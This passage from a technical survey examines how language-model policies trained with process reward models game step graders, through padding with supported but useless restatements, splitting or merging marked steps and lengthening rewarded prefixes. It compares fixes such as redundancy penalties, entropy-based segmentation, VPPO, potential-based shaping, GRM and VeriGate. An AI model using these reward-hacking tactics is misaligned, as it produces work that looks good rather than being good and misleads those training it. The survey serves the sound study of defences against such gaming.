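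The policy learned to write sentences that the passage supported but that did not help answer the question. In one example, it had to determine whether the director of *Wild City* or of *Codine* was born earlier. The passage gives both birth dates, in 1955 and 1921. The policy wrote several hundred words of reasoning, in which it stated at least seven times that Henri Colpi directed *Codine* and repeatedly noted that this "aligns" with the information provided. It mentioned the birth dates but never compared them.

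To discourage such text, FaithRL converts each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and finds the most similar earlier sentence, called the anchor. If the similarity exceeds 0.9 and the grader approves the new sentence, the sentence counts as redundant. The penalty grows each time the policy returns to the same anchor:

redundancy penalty = 0.2 × number of redundant sentences so far with this anchor

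The first repetition therefore earns 0.8 instead of 1, the second 0.6 and the fifth nothing. This penalty alone cannot push the reward below zero. The method can detect paraphrases, which the word-for-word check in the runs by Cheng and colleagues missed. A simpler version, which penalised a sentence for every similar one before it, was harsher on long responses and performed worse.

A policy could still avoid much of the penalty by paraphrasing many different sentences once each. Even repeating a single idea might incur little penalty, because if the third version of a sentence resembles the second more closely than the first, the second becomes its anchor and the count starts again.

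The team measured what each penalty contributed by training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B without it. The table gives averages over five question sets and five runs.

| Version | Answers supported by the passage | Answer accuracy (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 79.8% | 62.3 |
| Without the redundancy penalty | 77.9% | 61.1 |
| Without the penalty for word-for-word repetition | 74.1% | 54.7 |

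The redundancy penalty helped a little. Most of the difference in supported answers came from two of the five sets, TriviaQA (75.0% with the penalty and 70.5% without) and NewsQA (80.8% and 78.2%). On SQuAD, the policy did slightly better without it. The separate penalty for word-for-word repetition mattered much more, especially for accuracy. These figures measure only the answers. Nie and colleagues don't report how many redundant sentences the policy wrote with and without the redundancy penalty, so the penalty's effect on padding is unknown.

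They report that their check detected redundancy during training at rates of 15.5% for the DeepSeek model, 11.1% for Qwen3-0.6B and 9.8% for Qwen3-1.7B, but they don't specify whether these are shares of sentences or of responses. The penalty was already discouraging redundancy, so the rates might well have been higher without it.

### Padding without control of the boundaries

In most of these runs, the policy marked the ends of its steps with labels or line breaks, so it could have exploited the grading through both the step boundaries and the content. Nie and colleagues come closest to separating the two because their policy didn't mark its steps, although it could still influence where they were divided by writing shorter or longer sentences.

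The policy had little reason to split sentences. FaithRL gives every token the reward of its own sentence, without adding the rewards of later sentences, and subtracts the average over all tokens in the group. If the policy divides a supported sentence into two supported halves, each token still earns +1 and the average does not change, so the policy gains nothing. It does gain from replacing a risky inference with a safe restatement, because more of its text then earns +1. The padding therefore came from what the policy wrote, whereas much of the step inflation that Rahman and colleagues observed came from splitting.

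*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a critic, a model trained to write evaluations of answers, also began repeating the same critiques late in training. As it did, its process reward rose and its outcome reward fell. The researchers left the format unchanged and instructed the judge that scored the critiques to check for repeated arguments first.

The main remedies also did not change the step boundaries. Clip, Delta, the progress reward and CRM changed the reward a step could receive, and FaithRL compared the content of its sentences. All of them improved accuracy over the untreated runs, though the gain from FaithRL's redundancy penalty was small. This suggests that developers can reduce the damage from padding while still letting the policy mark its own steps, and that removing those marks would not be enough by itself.

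Step boundaries can still affect how much padding a policy must write to gain reward. In the runs by Gao and colleagues, a label and one word were enough to earn another score. If a program had instead cut the text every 100 tokens, dozens of these steps would have shared a single score. The policy would have needed far more text to earn the same reward, but if the reward were a sum of positive scores, each additional 100 tokens of restatement would still have increased it.

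## Taking the choice of boundaries away from the model

If a policy gains reward by moving the marks between its steps, a developer can ignore the marks and divide the text by another rule. Most such rules reduce the policy's control over the boundaries but don't remove it. If the text is divided into sentences, the policy can move a boundary by using a semicolon instead of a period. If the text is cut every 100 tokens, the policy can move a cut only by adding or deleting text before it. The rules that leave the policy the least control also depend least on the text's meaning, so they often cut an inference in half.

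### One mistake under three rules

The faulty solution to the problem about the fraction 2/5 is short enough to cut by hand:

> Call the numerator x. The denominator is 3x − 7. So x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. Then 5x = 2(3x − 7). So 5x = 6x − 7. So x = 7.

The fifth sentence is wrong, because 2 × 7 is 14. The table shows where the false equation falls under each of three rules. For the second rule, assume the policy was least certain at "Then", where it had to choose its next move, and at the 7 in 6x − 7. The third rule counts each word, number, letter and symbol as one token.

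| Rule | Segments that contain the false equation |
|---|---|
| Cut at the end of each sentence | "So 5x = 6x − 7." |
| Cut just before the two least certain tokens | "Then 5x = 2(3x − 7). So 5x = 6x −" and "7. So x = 7." |
| Cut every 15 tokens | "= 2(3x − 7). So 5x = 6x" and "− 7. So x = 7." |

Only the sentence rule puts the whole mistake in one segment. Under the token rule, the third segment ends at "5x = 6x", which a grader could read as an unfinished line or a false equation, and the wrong number appears in the fourth segment. Adding two words at the start of the solution would move that cut to just after the equals sign.

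The uncertainty rule cuts right at the wrong number only because we assumed the policy was unsure of its arithmetic. If the policy had been confident, the rule would not have cut there, and the false equation would be in the same segment as the correct line before it and the wrong answer after it.

### Tags, sentences and marker words

The smallest change is to teach the policy to draw better boundaries. Xiong and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B divide correct solutions into chunks that each serve one purpose, such as setting up an equation or checking an answer. They then fine-tuned smaller models to tag these chunks as they write solutions. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose only from 44.2% to 44.7% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and stayed at 73.3% for a 7-billion-parameter one. The team expects larger benefits for models that reason at length, where splitting at blank lines produces more than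 150 steps of about 30 tokens each, but did not test any such models.

The policy still writes the tags, so reinforcement learning could change where it puts them, as happened in the runs by Rahman and colleagues. Xiong and colleagues used their judge to reject faulty chunks while the policy was writing and to help pick training examples, but they never used its scores as a reinforcement learning reward for the policy. To pick the examples, they chose among correct solutions by average chunk score, then fine-tuned the policy once on the selected solutions. Average accuracy on two test sets was 63.0%, compared with 60.9% when they selected only for correct answers. Averaging can favour extra high-scoring chunks here too, but a policy has little opportunity to learn that from a single round of selection.

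Another idea is to grade neighbouring steps together, so that a policy gains less from isolating or burying a single step. The Hierarchical Reward Model, from *Towards Hierarchical Multi-Step Reward Models for Enhanced Reasoning in Large Language Models*, is trained on single steps and every overlapping pair of neighbours, but in use it scores one step at a time.

Each pair takes the label of its second step, with "neutral" counting as negative. A pair is therefore negative whenever its second step makes no progress, even if the first step is good. The researchers chose this rule to discourage idle reasoning, and it is one of the few labelling rules that count against padding. But like the rule of Hu and colleagues, it gives a positive label to a wrong step followed by a good one, even if the second doesn't correct the first.

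The researchers tested the grader in a search that picks the best of several candidates for each step. Raising the number of candidates from 2 to 24 lowered accuracy from 70.0% to 57.7% with an ordinary PRM but raised it from 72.2% to 80.0% with the hierarchical one. The gain is encouraging because more candidates make the search more likely to find a step that the grader overrates. The test set was probably small, though, since every accuracy in this comparison is consistent with a set of 90 problems. With automatic labels instead of human ones, the hierarchical PRM's lead was smaller (73.6% against 68.8% on MATH-500 with 512 candidates).

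The researchers did no reinforcement learning because they lacked the computing power. Even a grader that scored pairs of steps would still be exploitable, because a policy that writes one-word steps shrinks a two-step window to two words.

Cutting at sentence ends did not stop the policy trained with FaithRL from padding. In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) studied models that had to follow a chain of equations or logical rules to a conclusion, or recognise that the premises were insufficient. They tried dividing the reasoning at sentence ends, line breaks and step tags. The step rewards came from a language model acting as judge, a program that checked intermediate values, or rules based on the model's uncertainty. None of these boundaries or rewards gave a useful learning signal for any of three models on either of two datasets.

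The team gives no figures for these attempts. It attributes the failures to the difficulty of designing a reward for each step, which differed greatly between algebra and logic. Since all three kinds of boundary failed, the boundaries were probably not the main obstacle. The algebra task was also hard to learn without step scores. With an outcome reward alone, all three models ended up treating every question as unanswerable. In these attempts the policy failed to learn from the grader, which is a different problem from learning to exploit it.

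### Does comparison within a group cancel the bias?

A rule can also look for particular words. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Step-GRPO*, start a new step wherever a reasoning model writes a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". They don't grade the steps. They count them, and among correct solutions they favour those with fewer steps than average:

reward = 0.1 × correct × [1 − 0.5 × tanh((steps − average) / average)] + 0.9 × format

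Here "correct" and "format" are each 1 or 0, and the function tanh keeps the adjustment within fixed limits. The average covers only the correct solutions in the group.

A word list will miss some steps. Chen and colleagues argue that this does little harm, because the bias applies equally to every response in a group and so doesn't change their ranking. Their argument holds only if the responses use the listed words at about the same rate.

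Suppose one correct response checks its work four times and writes "Wait" each time. The program counts five steps, including the final one. Another correct response checks its work eight times but introduces six of the checks with a phrase that isn't on the list, so the program counts three. The average count is four, and the rewards are 0.988 and 1.012. If the group contains only these two responses, GRPO turns the small difference into advantages of −1 and +1, favouring the response that checks its work twice as often. Training would then teach the policy to avoid the listed words.

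The published results don't suggest that this happened on a large scale. Adding the step reward cut the average response from 7,941 tokens to 6,901, which swapping one phrase for another could not do. GPT-4o divided the responses by meaning and found 10.9% of the steps redundant, the smallest share for any model in the comparison. But Chen and colleagues don't report how often their policy switched to unlisted phrases. The same objection applies to a step grader, because comparing responses within a group cancels a bias only when all of them share it.

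### Cuts where the model is uncertain

A language model assigns a probability to every candidate token before choosing one. When the chosen token has a low probability, the reasoning could often have gone another way. *AdaptiveStep* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) ends a step at each such token. It sets the threshold so that 2% of tokens fall below it, a figure taken from an estimate of how much human thinking is deep thinking.

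The resulting cuts had little to do with layout, and only 2.7% fell on line breaks. Mathematical expressions made up 3.85% of the tokens but contained 21% of the cuts. In programs, 80% of the cuts fell in comments, mostly comments describing the plan for the next lines.

A policy can't reliably move these cuts by adding line breaks. But with a fixed threshold, the number of steps depends on how confident the policy is. Reinforcement learning often makes policies more confident, which would produce fewer and longer steps even if the reasoning stayed the same. *AdaptiveStep* did not encounter this problem because it used its graders to rank solutions and guide the choice of tokens, not to train a policy.

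A threshold can also produce too many cuts. *Believe Your Model* (2026) monitors a model's confidence at each step as it answers. The researchers tried cutting at tokens with high entropy, where the model spread its probability over many candidates. This made the steps so short that they imposed a minimum length of 200, presumably in tokens. They consider blank lines more suitable boundaries for their own method.

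Process Relative Policy Optimization limits the number of cuts instead. Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PRPO*, take the five tokens with the highest entropy, drop any that lie within ten tokens of another, and cut at the rest. A response therefore has at most six segments, whether it has 100 tokens or 1,000. A Qwen step grader scores each segment, and every token receives the score of its own segment together with a term for the final answer:

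token advantage = (segment score − 0.5) / 0.289 + (answer reward − group average)

The constants are the mean and standard deviation of a score that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Splitting a step earns nothing extra, because the number of segments is limited and the formula doesn't add up the scores of later segments. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 64.4% on MATH with this method, compared with 61.2% for a policy trained without step scores. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 72.0% and 69.8%.

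The policy can still influence the segments. Once a response has reached the limit of six segments, extra text makes each one longer, and errors may be harder to spot in a long segment. The policy could also move its peaks of uncertainty closer together. The published procedure picks the five peaks first and does not replace the ones it drops, so a response whose peaks all lie within ten tokens of each other would have only two segments. Either method would probably be harder to learn than adding a line break.

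PRPO's reward also penalises long responses directly. The penalty is 0 up to 1,024 tokens and the length divided by 1,024 above that. It therefore jumps to just over 1 at the threshold, about half the reward difference between a right and a wrong answer. If the policy didn't pad its responses, that may be due more to this penalty than to the segmentation.

These boundaries also don't protect against text that the grader overrates. When every answer in a group is wrong, the answer term is zero, and a segment that scores 0.9 still receives an advantage of +1.38. When Ding and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the step scores alone, its responses grew shorter and eventually became meaningless strings.

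The fixed constants were important for stability. When the team instead normalised each score against the scores in the current group, accuracy peaked at 64.0% but dropped to nearly zero from the sixth pass through the data. Ding and colleagues believe that once most of the policy's work was good, necessary segments that scored slightly lower than the rest received extremely negative advantages.

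### A separate model that segments

A developer could also have a second language model divide each response into steps. Xiong and colleagues used Llama this way to prepare their training examples, and the same procedure could run on every response during training. If the second model divides text by meaning, most cosmetic changes, such as extra line breaks, should not move the boundaries, so the policy would gain little by splitting one line of algebra into three.

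However, the cuts would still depend on what the policy writes. One rule Xiong and colleagues gave Llama was to start a new chunk when the solution changes purpose, for example to add an explanatory side note. A restatement in the middle of a calculation could therefore get its own chunk and score. Because the segmenter is also a learned model, the policy might learn phrases that make the segmenter more or less likely to cut.

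This method also adds a model call for every response, and the output isn't always usable. Xiong and colleagues generated eight divisions of each solution and kept only those that followed the format and reproduced the original text exactly. During training, a developer would need a fallback for responses where every attempt fails.

The reward formula must also use the new boundaries. In the one-step collapse that Rahman and colleagues observed, the grader identified its own steps, but the reward formula still counted only one step.

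### What fixed cuts cost

The simplest rule starts a new step after a fixed number of tokens or divides each response into equal parts. The policy can move these boundaries only by changing how much text it writes, and the effect on its score is hard to predict, so training has little to reinforce. However, the boundaries also split inferences midway, so the grader receives fragments unlike the complete steps it was trained on.

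Graders seem to rank solutions almost as well when the model doesn't choose the step boundaries. *AdaptiveStep* kept several graders fixed and changed only the points at which they scored a solution. Each grader picked the best of 64 solutions, judging each by its lowest score.

| Grader | Right picks at its usual cuts | Right picks at five random positions |
|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveStep, based on Llama | 90.45% | 90.22% |
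| AdaptiveStep, based on Mistral | 85.82% | 86.96% |
| Math-Shepherd | 86.50% | 86.20% |
| ER-PRM | 88.70% | 87.71% |

The usual cuts were at low-confidence tokens for the first two graders and at line breaks for the last two. No result changed by much more than a point, and one grader did better with cuts at random positions.

Training was far more sensitive. Ding and colleagues repeated their run with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, using the same grader and reward formula but different cuts.

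| Cuts during training | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| No step scores | 61.2% |
| Five random positions, at least ten tokens apart | 2.4% |
| Six equal parts | 29.8% |
| Up to five entropy peaks | 64.4% |

The model scored 49.8% before training, with four worked examples in its prompt, so training with either of the cruder rules made it worse. Ding and colleagues suggest that the segments these rules produce mix correct and incorrect reasoning, so any score rewards some mistakes or punishes some sound steps. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because dividing a long solution at five entropy peaks must also produce mixed segments.

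Unfamiliar text doesn't fully explain the difference either. The Qwen grader's developers trained it on steps that end at blank lines, so steps cut at entropy peaks are unfamiliar to it too. Random and equal cuts may simply produce noisier scores, since the same reasoning can stay whole in one response and be split in another. Ding and colleagues give only one accuracy for each rule, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between runs.

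This experiment comes close to directly testing whether the policy should choose the step boundaries, because it changes the cuts while keeping the grader and reward formula fixed. But none of its runs cut at blank lines or step labels written by the policy. It shows that bad cuts can ruin training, but not whether the policy's own cuts would have done better or worse than cuts at entropy peaks.

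Fixed cuts cause much less trouble when no grader has to read the segments. *Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates the policy's chance of success at each boundary by sampling several continuations from there and checking their answers. A segment's advantage is the change in that chance from its start to its end, much like the progress reward of Setlur and colleagues.

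A language model can continue from the middle of a sentence as easily as from the end, so the segments don't have to be complete thoughts. One version of the method gives each segment a fixed number of tokens, and another ends a segment after a fixed number of low-probability tokens. Guo and colleagues developed the second version because the chance of success often stays the same across a short segment of fixed length, which makes the comparison uninformative.

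On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, their policies were 6 to 12 percentage points more accurate than policies trained with two standard methods. On MATH-500, with responses limited to about 2,000 or 4,000 tokens, the gain over GRPO was 7 to 11 points. These comparisons test the whole method, so they don't isolate the effect of its boundaries.

Adding boundaries doesn't raise the total advantage. If the policy has a 60% chance of success at the start and ends with a right answer, its segment advantages add up to 0.4, whether there are three segments or thirty. A filler sentence can still get credit if it shares a segment with a decisive step. An optional part of the method limits this by applying the advantage only to low-probability tokens, and a restatement probably contains few of those. The main drawbacks are that the method requires extra continuations and only works on problems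 with known answers.

### Rewards without steps

A reward can also do without steps altogether. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) obtains a score for every token from a model trained only on whether whole solutions are right. The model's score for a response compares two probabilities:

response score = β × log(probability under the reward model / probability under a reference model)

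The constant β sets the scale. Training raises this score for right solutions and lowers it for wrong ones. Because the logarithm of a text's probability is a sum over its tokens, the score is exactly the sum of its token scores. Three tokens that score +0.3, −0.1 and +0.2 contribute 0.4 however a developer groups them, so moving a boundary cannot raise the total.

Zheng and colleagues use the term "implicit PRMs" for graders that need no step labels. *Free Process Rewards* trained its implicit PRMs on 33,000 sets of mathematics instructions, each with eight solutions. Adding step-level data brought no further improvement, which suggests that a grader doesn't need a definition of a step, at least for ranking solutions.

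PRIME (Cui et al., 2025) uses these token scores as rewards in reinforcement learning and computes advantages directly from them (*Beyond Pipelines*, 2025). According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME derives these rewards from outcome labels during training and combines them with a reward for the final answer. PRIME compares each response with the others in its group but does not divide by the standard deviation, so, unlike GRPO, it doesn't magnify tiny differences.

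The policy still chooses the words and length of its response. If the reward model rates restatements as more typical of right solutions than the reference model does, each restatement adds to the total reward. Continued training of the reward model should limit this, because padding that appears equally often in right and wrong solutions doesn't help distinguish them. But such padding would then receive roughly zero reward, not a penalty. And if the method subtracts an average at every token, the length of a response can affect its advantage just as the number of steps did in the runs that collapsed to one step.

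An outcome reward alone leaves no step boundaries to exploit. DeepSeek chose this approach for its reasoning model R1, which it trained mainly with rewards computed by rules. In its January 2025 report on the model, the company gave three reasons for not using a PRM:

- It is hard to define a fine-grained step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labelling does not scale.
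- A learned grader leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more resources and complicates the training process.

DeepSeek found PRMs useful for ranking answers and guiding a search, but judged the benefit too small to justify the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning. Of DeepSeek's objections, fixed segmentation addresses only the difficulty of defining a step, and it does so by choosing a rule without finding out what a step is. The grader also still adds computation. In PRPO's runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, it increased the time per training step from 46.8 to 80.8 seconds.

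Rewarding only the answer doesn't guarantee concise reasoning. Chen and colleagues argue that it encourages wordiness, because longer reasoning is more likely to reach the right answer. But in their own experiments, training on correctness shortened the responses of three Qwen3 models by 10% to 13% and lengthened those of a Llama-based model by 9%.

Papers published in 2026 divide reasoning in different ways. *Believe Your Model* still splits it at blank lines, PRPO splits it at entropy peaks, and Step-GRPO counts marker words. The two training methods, PRPO and Step-GRPO, still check the final answer. PRPO adds a step grader's scores to that check, but Step-GRPO doesn't grade the steps.

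## Changing what a model-written step can earn

A developer can also let the policy place the step marks but change the reward so that moving a mark raises it less or not at all. The grader then still receives whole steps, unlike when the text is cut at random or into equal parts. One such reward uses the grader only to find the first mistake. Another is based on changes in the score instead of the score itself, and a third uses step scores only when checking the answers provides no training signal.

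### Crediting the text before the first error

In *Save the Good Prefix* (January 2026), Liu and colleagues introduced Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO). They instructed the policy to label its steps "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, and a program split each response at these labels. The policy learned the format during training, without fine-tuning beforehand.

When the final answer is wrong, a Qwen step grader scores every step, and the first step below 0.8 counts as the first error. The team chose this threshold using 1,700 wrong solutions from ProcessBench. The grader picked the right step in 63.2% of them, an earlier one in 25.0% and a later one in 7.3%, and found no error in 4.5%. Picking a step before the real error does little harm, because the policy still gets credit only for sound text. Late picks reward a mistake, and a threshold of 0.5 would have doubled their share to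 14.6%.

Every token of a correct solution earns 1. In a wrong solution, the tokens of the good prefix earn 0.5 and the rest earn 0. If the grader finds no error in a wrong solution, every token earns 0, so the policy can't gain by hiding its mistake completely. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average.

The model can gain by splitting the faulty step. In the earlier example with six steps of 50 tokens, an extra label just before the error lengthened the good prefix from 150 tokens to 190. If the group also contains three copies of the solution without the extra label, the advantage of the 40 tokens added to the prefix changes from −0.25 to +0.23, although the reasoning is the same.

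When Liu and colleagues rewarded the whole good prefix, the policy's average number of steps on 2025 AIME problems rose substantially during training. One example problem gives f(x) = ax + b, g(x) = −3x + 5, and x + 7 as the inverse of f(g(x)), and asks for a − b. The policy took 26 steps to reach the right answer, 5. Two of the steps only restate the given inverse, and two consecutive steps announce the same substitution.

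To discourage this, the team stopped rewarding the last part of the good prefix. The number of steps then stayed stable, and the policy solved the same problem in four steps. The two solutions also use somewhat different algebra, so they differ in more than where their steps begin and end. The table shows Qwen3-4B-Base's average accuracy on eight benchmarks under different rewards, including two older ones whose incentives were worked out in an earlier section.

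| Training reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Right answers only (GRPO) | 33.7% |
| Right answers only, without dividing by the standard deviation | 34.0% |
| Right answers mixed with the mean step score | 31.8% |
| Partial credit for the share of steps before the error | 32.4% |
| VPPO, whole good prefix | 34.4% |
| VPPO, cut by a tenth of the response's length | 34.5% |
| VPPO, cut by 200 tokens | 34.9% |
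| VPPO, cut by the length of the prompt | 35.4% |

VPPO also omits the division by the standard deviation, so the fairest comparison is 35.4% against 34.0%. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the corresponding figures are 38.0% and 37.0%, and about three quarters of that gain comes from one competition.

Liu and colleagues explain that the cut creates an unrewarded buffer, so small steps just before the error no longer add rewarded text. This explanation is incomplete, because the buffer moves with the boundary. In the example, with a 60-token prompt, splitting still increases the rewarded text by 40 tokens, from 90 to 130. However, the added credit now goes to text in steps 2 and 3, well before the new label. An update changes the probability of the tokens that receive the credit, so it probably does less to encourage labels close to the error.

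The cut also has little effect on padding near the start of a solution. A restatement that scores 0.95 passes the threshold, and its tokens earn 0.5 if they come early enough. Those tokens have a positive advantage whenever the group's average is below 0.5, as it usually is on hard problems.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that VPPO still depends on the step labels and that the best cut length may differ in other settings. They prove that VPPO can learn hard problems from far fewer samples than an outcome reward requires. Their proof assumes a fixed number of steps and a grader that always finds the first error, so it doesn't cover a policy that splits its steps.

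The size of the partial reward matters too. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered VPPO's accuracy to 33.0%, below GRPO's. *Cliff* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect when a stronger language model marked the first mistake in each response. With no positive reward for the text before the mistake, the good prefix, the policy averaged 65.7% on four mathematics benchmarks and 1,506 tokens per response. When the good prefix earned as much as a correct solution, accuracy fell to 64.0% and responses grew to 1,959 tokens. Setting the reward to zero removes the incentive to lengthen the prefix, but the method then learns nothing from groups in which every answer is wrong.

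Credit for a good prefix can also discourage a model from finishing. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trial with agents that search for information to answer questions. When the agents received credit for the turns before their first error, they did not commit to an answer in 96% of attempts. VPPO's rule for solutions without a detected error should help, because it gives 0 to a response that has no detected error but stops before giving an answer.

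### Rewarding the change in a score

Potential-based shaping gives every state a score, called its potential, and rewards each step for the change in that score. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) recounts, Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that adding such a reward to a task does not change which behaviour is best. For a written solution, the state is the text so far, and the potential could be a grader's estimate of the chance of success.

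Let P₀ be the score before the first step and Pₖ the score after step k. Without discounting, step k earns Pₖ − Pₖ₋₁, and the rewards for n steps add up to:

(P₁ − P₀) + (P₂ − P₁) + … + (Pₙ − Pₙ₋₁) = Pₙ − P₀

Each score between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The table applies this to a solution with scores of 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, where 0.3 is the score before the first step.

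| Version | Scores | Changes | Total | Plain sum of step scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 | +0.2, 0, +0.3 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Last step split in two | 0.3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 | +0.2, 0, +0.2, +0.1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| All steps merged | 0.3, 0.8 | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Middle step overrated | 0.3, 0.5, 0.9, 0.8 | +0.2, +0.4, −0.1 | 0.5 | 2.2 |

A model gains no reward by splitting or merging steps, provided the final score stays the same. It also gets no reward for the middle step of the original, which leaves the score at 0.5, as a restatement should. Setlur and colleagues' progress reward has this form, and Gao and colleagues' Delta reward is related.

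A drop in the score must reduce the reward by as much as an equal rise increases it. If a developer ignored the drops, a policy whose score rose from 0.3 to 0.5, fell to 0.2 and recovered to 0.8 would earn a total reward of 0.8 instead of 0.5, so it would gain by making a mistake and correcting it. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* avoids this by rewarding a step only for the amount by which its score exceeds every earlier score.

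### Conditions on the guarantee

The total of 0.5 still depends on the final score. If a wrong solution ends with a confident summary that the grader overrates, the policy earns more reward by writing such endings. For tasks that end, the guarantee therefore requires a final potential of zero. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step subtracts the potential added by the previous step, but no step follows the last one to subtract its potential.

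With a final potential of zero, every solution in the table earns a total of 0 − 0.3 = −0.3 from its steps, so only the outcome reward can distinguish them. According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), the guarantee then holds even if the potentials are wrong.

With this protection, every solution has the same total when every answer to a problem is wrong, so an algorithm that compares only totals learns nothing from the grader. The step scores can still help an algorithm that credits each step separately. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) keeps nonzero final potentials, giving up the guarantee to speed up learning.

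Discounting can again give the model an incentive to merge steps. With a discount factor of γ per step, each step's reward is γ times the new score minus the old one, and the discounted total over n steps is γⁿPₙ − P₀, where P₀ is the starting score and Pₙ the final one. If γ is 0.9 and the score rises from 0.3 to 0.8, the total is 0.42 for one step, 0.28 for three and 0.13 for six. Setting the final potential Pₙ to zero removes this difference, although a discounted outcome reward would still favour fewer steps.

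Group normalisation can have the same effect if the algorithm subtracts a positive average once for every step, as it did when solutions collapsed to a single step. A developer who uses shaping should therefore subtract the average once per solution.

### Shaping in training runs

Plain shaping doesn't penalise padding. In *SHAPE*, Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026) point out that under a similar reward, a wordy segment earns as much as a concise one that makes the same progress. Their method multiplies the new score by a factor that falls from 1 to 0.9 as the segment gets longer, so a long segment that leaves the score unchanged at 0.5 earns 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.05. With SHAPE, three models averaged 2.6 to 3.8 points higher accuracy than with GRPO and used 23% to 32% fewer tokens. SHAPE splits the text at peaks of uncertainty and estimates potentials by sampling answers, so these results don't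 test a learned grader or boundaries that the policy marks.

In *From Correctness to Utility*, Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026) trained a grader, the Prefix Utility Model (PUM), to rank partial solutions by how much each one raises the success rate of six small models. During reinforcement learning, the reward for each new segment of a solution was the resulting change in PUM's score. The table shows the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on four mathematics benchmarks.

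| Grader | Step rewards only | Step rewards and right answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.2% |
| Ordinary PRM | 47.9% | 53.6% |
| PQM | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| PUM | 57.2% | 58.1% |

When the policy trained only on rewards from the ordinary PRM or PQM, its responses grew longer and earned high process scores while accuracy fell. Training on PUM's rewards remained stable. The three graders learned from different labels, so it is unclear how much of PUM's advantage comes from rewarding changes. Building PUM took 6.7 million sampled continuations on problems with known answers.

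### Correcting a grader's rewards after the fact

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, start from ordinary step scores and correct them. Their first method, a version of Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), subtracts the solution's own average:

GRM reward = step score − average step score in the same solution

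These rewards add up to zero for any number of steps, so a solution's total equals its verifiable reward. The second method, Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS), changes the rewards only where necessary. It raises the totals of correct solutions to that of the best correct one, and lowers a wrong solution's total if it would otherwise match or exceed that level. Forbes and colleagues prove that neither method changes which policies are optimal, though for GRM they assume no discounting.

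The methods were tested on about 84,000 existing solutions to 5,750 questions from the VersaPRM dataset, where each line is labeled +1 or −1. For each question, the test was to find the solution with the highest total of step rewards and verifiable reward. The percentages below are shares of all solutions.

| Step reward | Wrong solutions with the highest total | Right solutions below the highest total |
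|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 3.2% | 44.8% |
| Delta | 13.5% | 0.6% |
| GRM | 0% | 0% |
| ADOPS | 0% | 0% |

The 44.8% is less alarming than it looks because a sum of labels usually puts only one or a few solutions first, so many right solutions must rank below another right one. More worrying, about 30% of the top solutions were wrong with the original labels (3.2 of 10.6 points), compared with about 21% with Delta. Forbes and colleagues don't separate out questions that had no right solution, where a positive step reward can put a wrong solution first without displacing a right one.

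The zeros for GRM follow from its formula, so they would hold for any labels. Forbes and colleagues didn't train a policy, so their results show that the original labels create bad incentives but not how a model would learn under the corrected rewards.

GRM's guarantee concerns a solution's total reward, but many algorithms credit each step with its own reward and all later ones. For labels of 1, 1, −1 and 1, the GRM rewards are 0.5, 0.5, −1.5 and 0.5, so the faulty third step is credited with −1.5 + 0.5 = −1. If the policy adds four restatements labelled 1 at the end, the average label rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and the third step's credit becomes −0.5. The total reward is still zero, but training discourages the mistake less. Under potential-based shaping with a final potential of zero, later padding can't weaken the penalty this way, because the remaining step rewards always add up to minus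 the current score.

ADOPS leaves a different gap because it scores wrong solutions below right ones but still lets wrong solutions score differently from each other. When every answer in a group is wrong, padding can still raise a solution's score.

### Step scores when every answer is wrong

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer is wrong, because the rewards are all equal. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses step scores only in these groups and ordinary GRPO otherwise. In an all-wrong group, each step's credit is the sum of its own score and all later scores, normalised across the group. The policy marks its steps with blank lines.

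The table shows results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, averaged here over the six benchmarks that the team reported.

| Training reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Right answers only | 24.8% |
| Product of step scores, in every group | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, only when all answers are wrong | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step credit, in every group | 21.7% |
| VeriGate's step credit, only when all answers are wrong | 27.8% |

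Restricting the step scores to all-wrong groups mattered much more than the formula applied to them. Agrawal and colleagues report average improvements over GRPO of about 20% for this model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one. These are averages of relative gains, which are inflated when baseline scores are low. One additional AIME problem counts as a 50% improvement for the larger model. In percentage points, the average gains are 3.0 and 1.6.

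The restriction also leaves the grader with more influence than it may seem to. Before training, every sampled answer was wrong for 46% of problems in the MATH training set and 83% of those in the harder DAPO-MATH set. On a hard dataset, most of the useful updates could therefore come from step scores.

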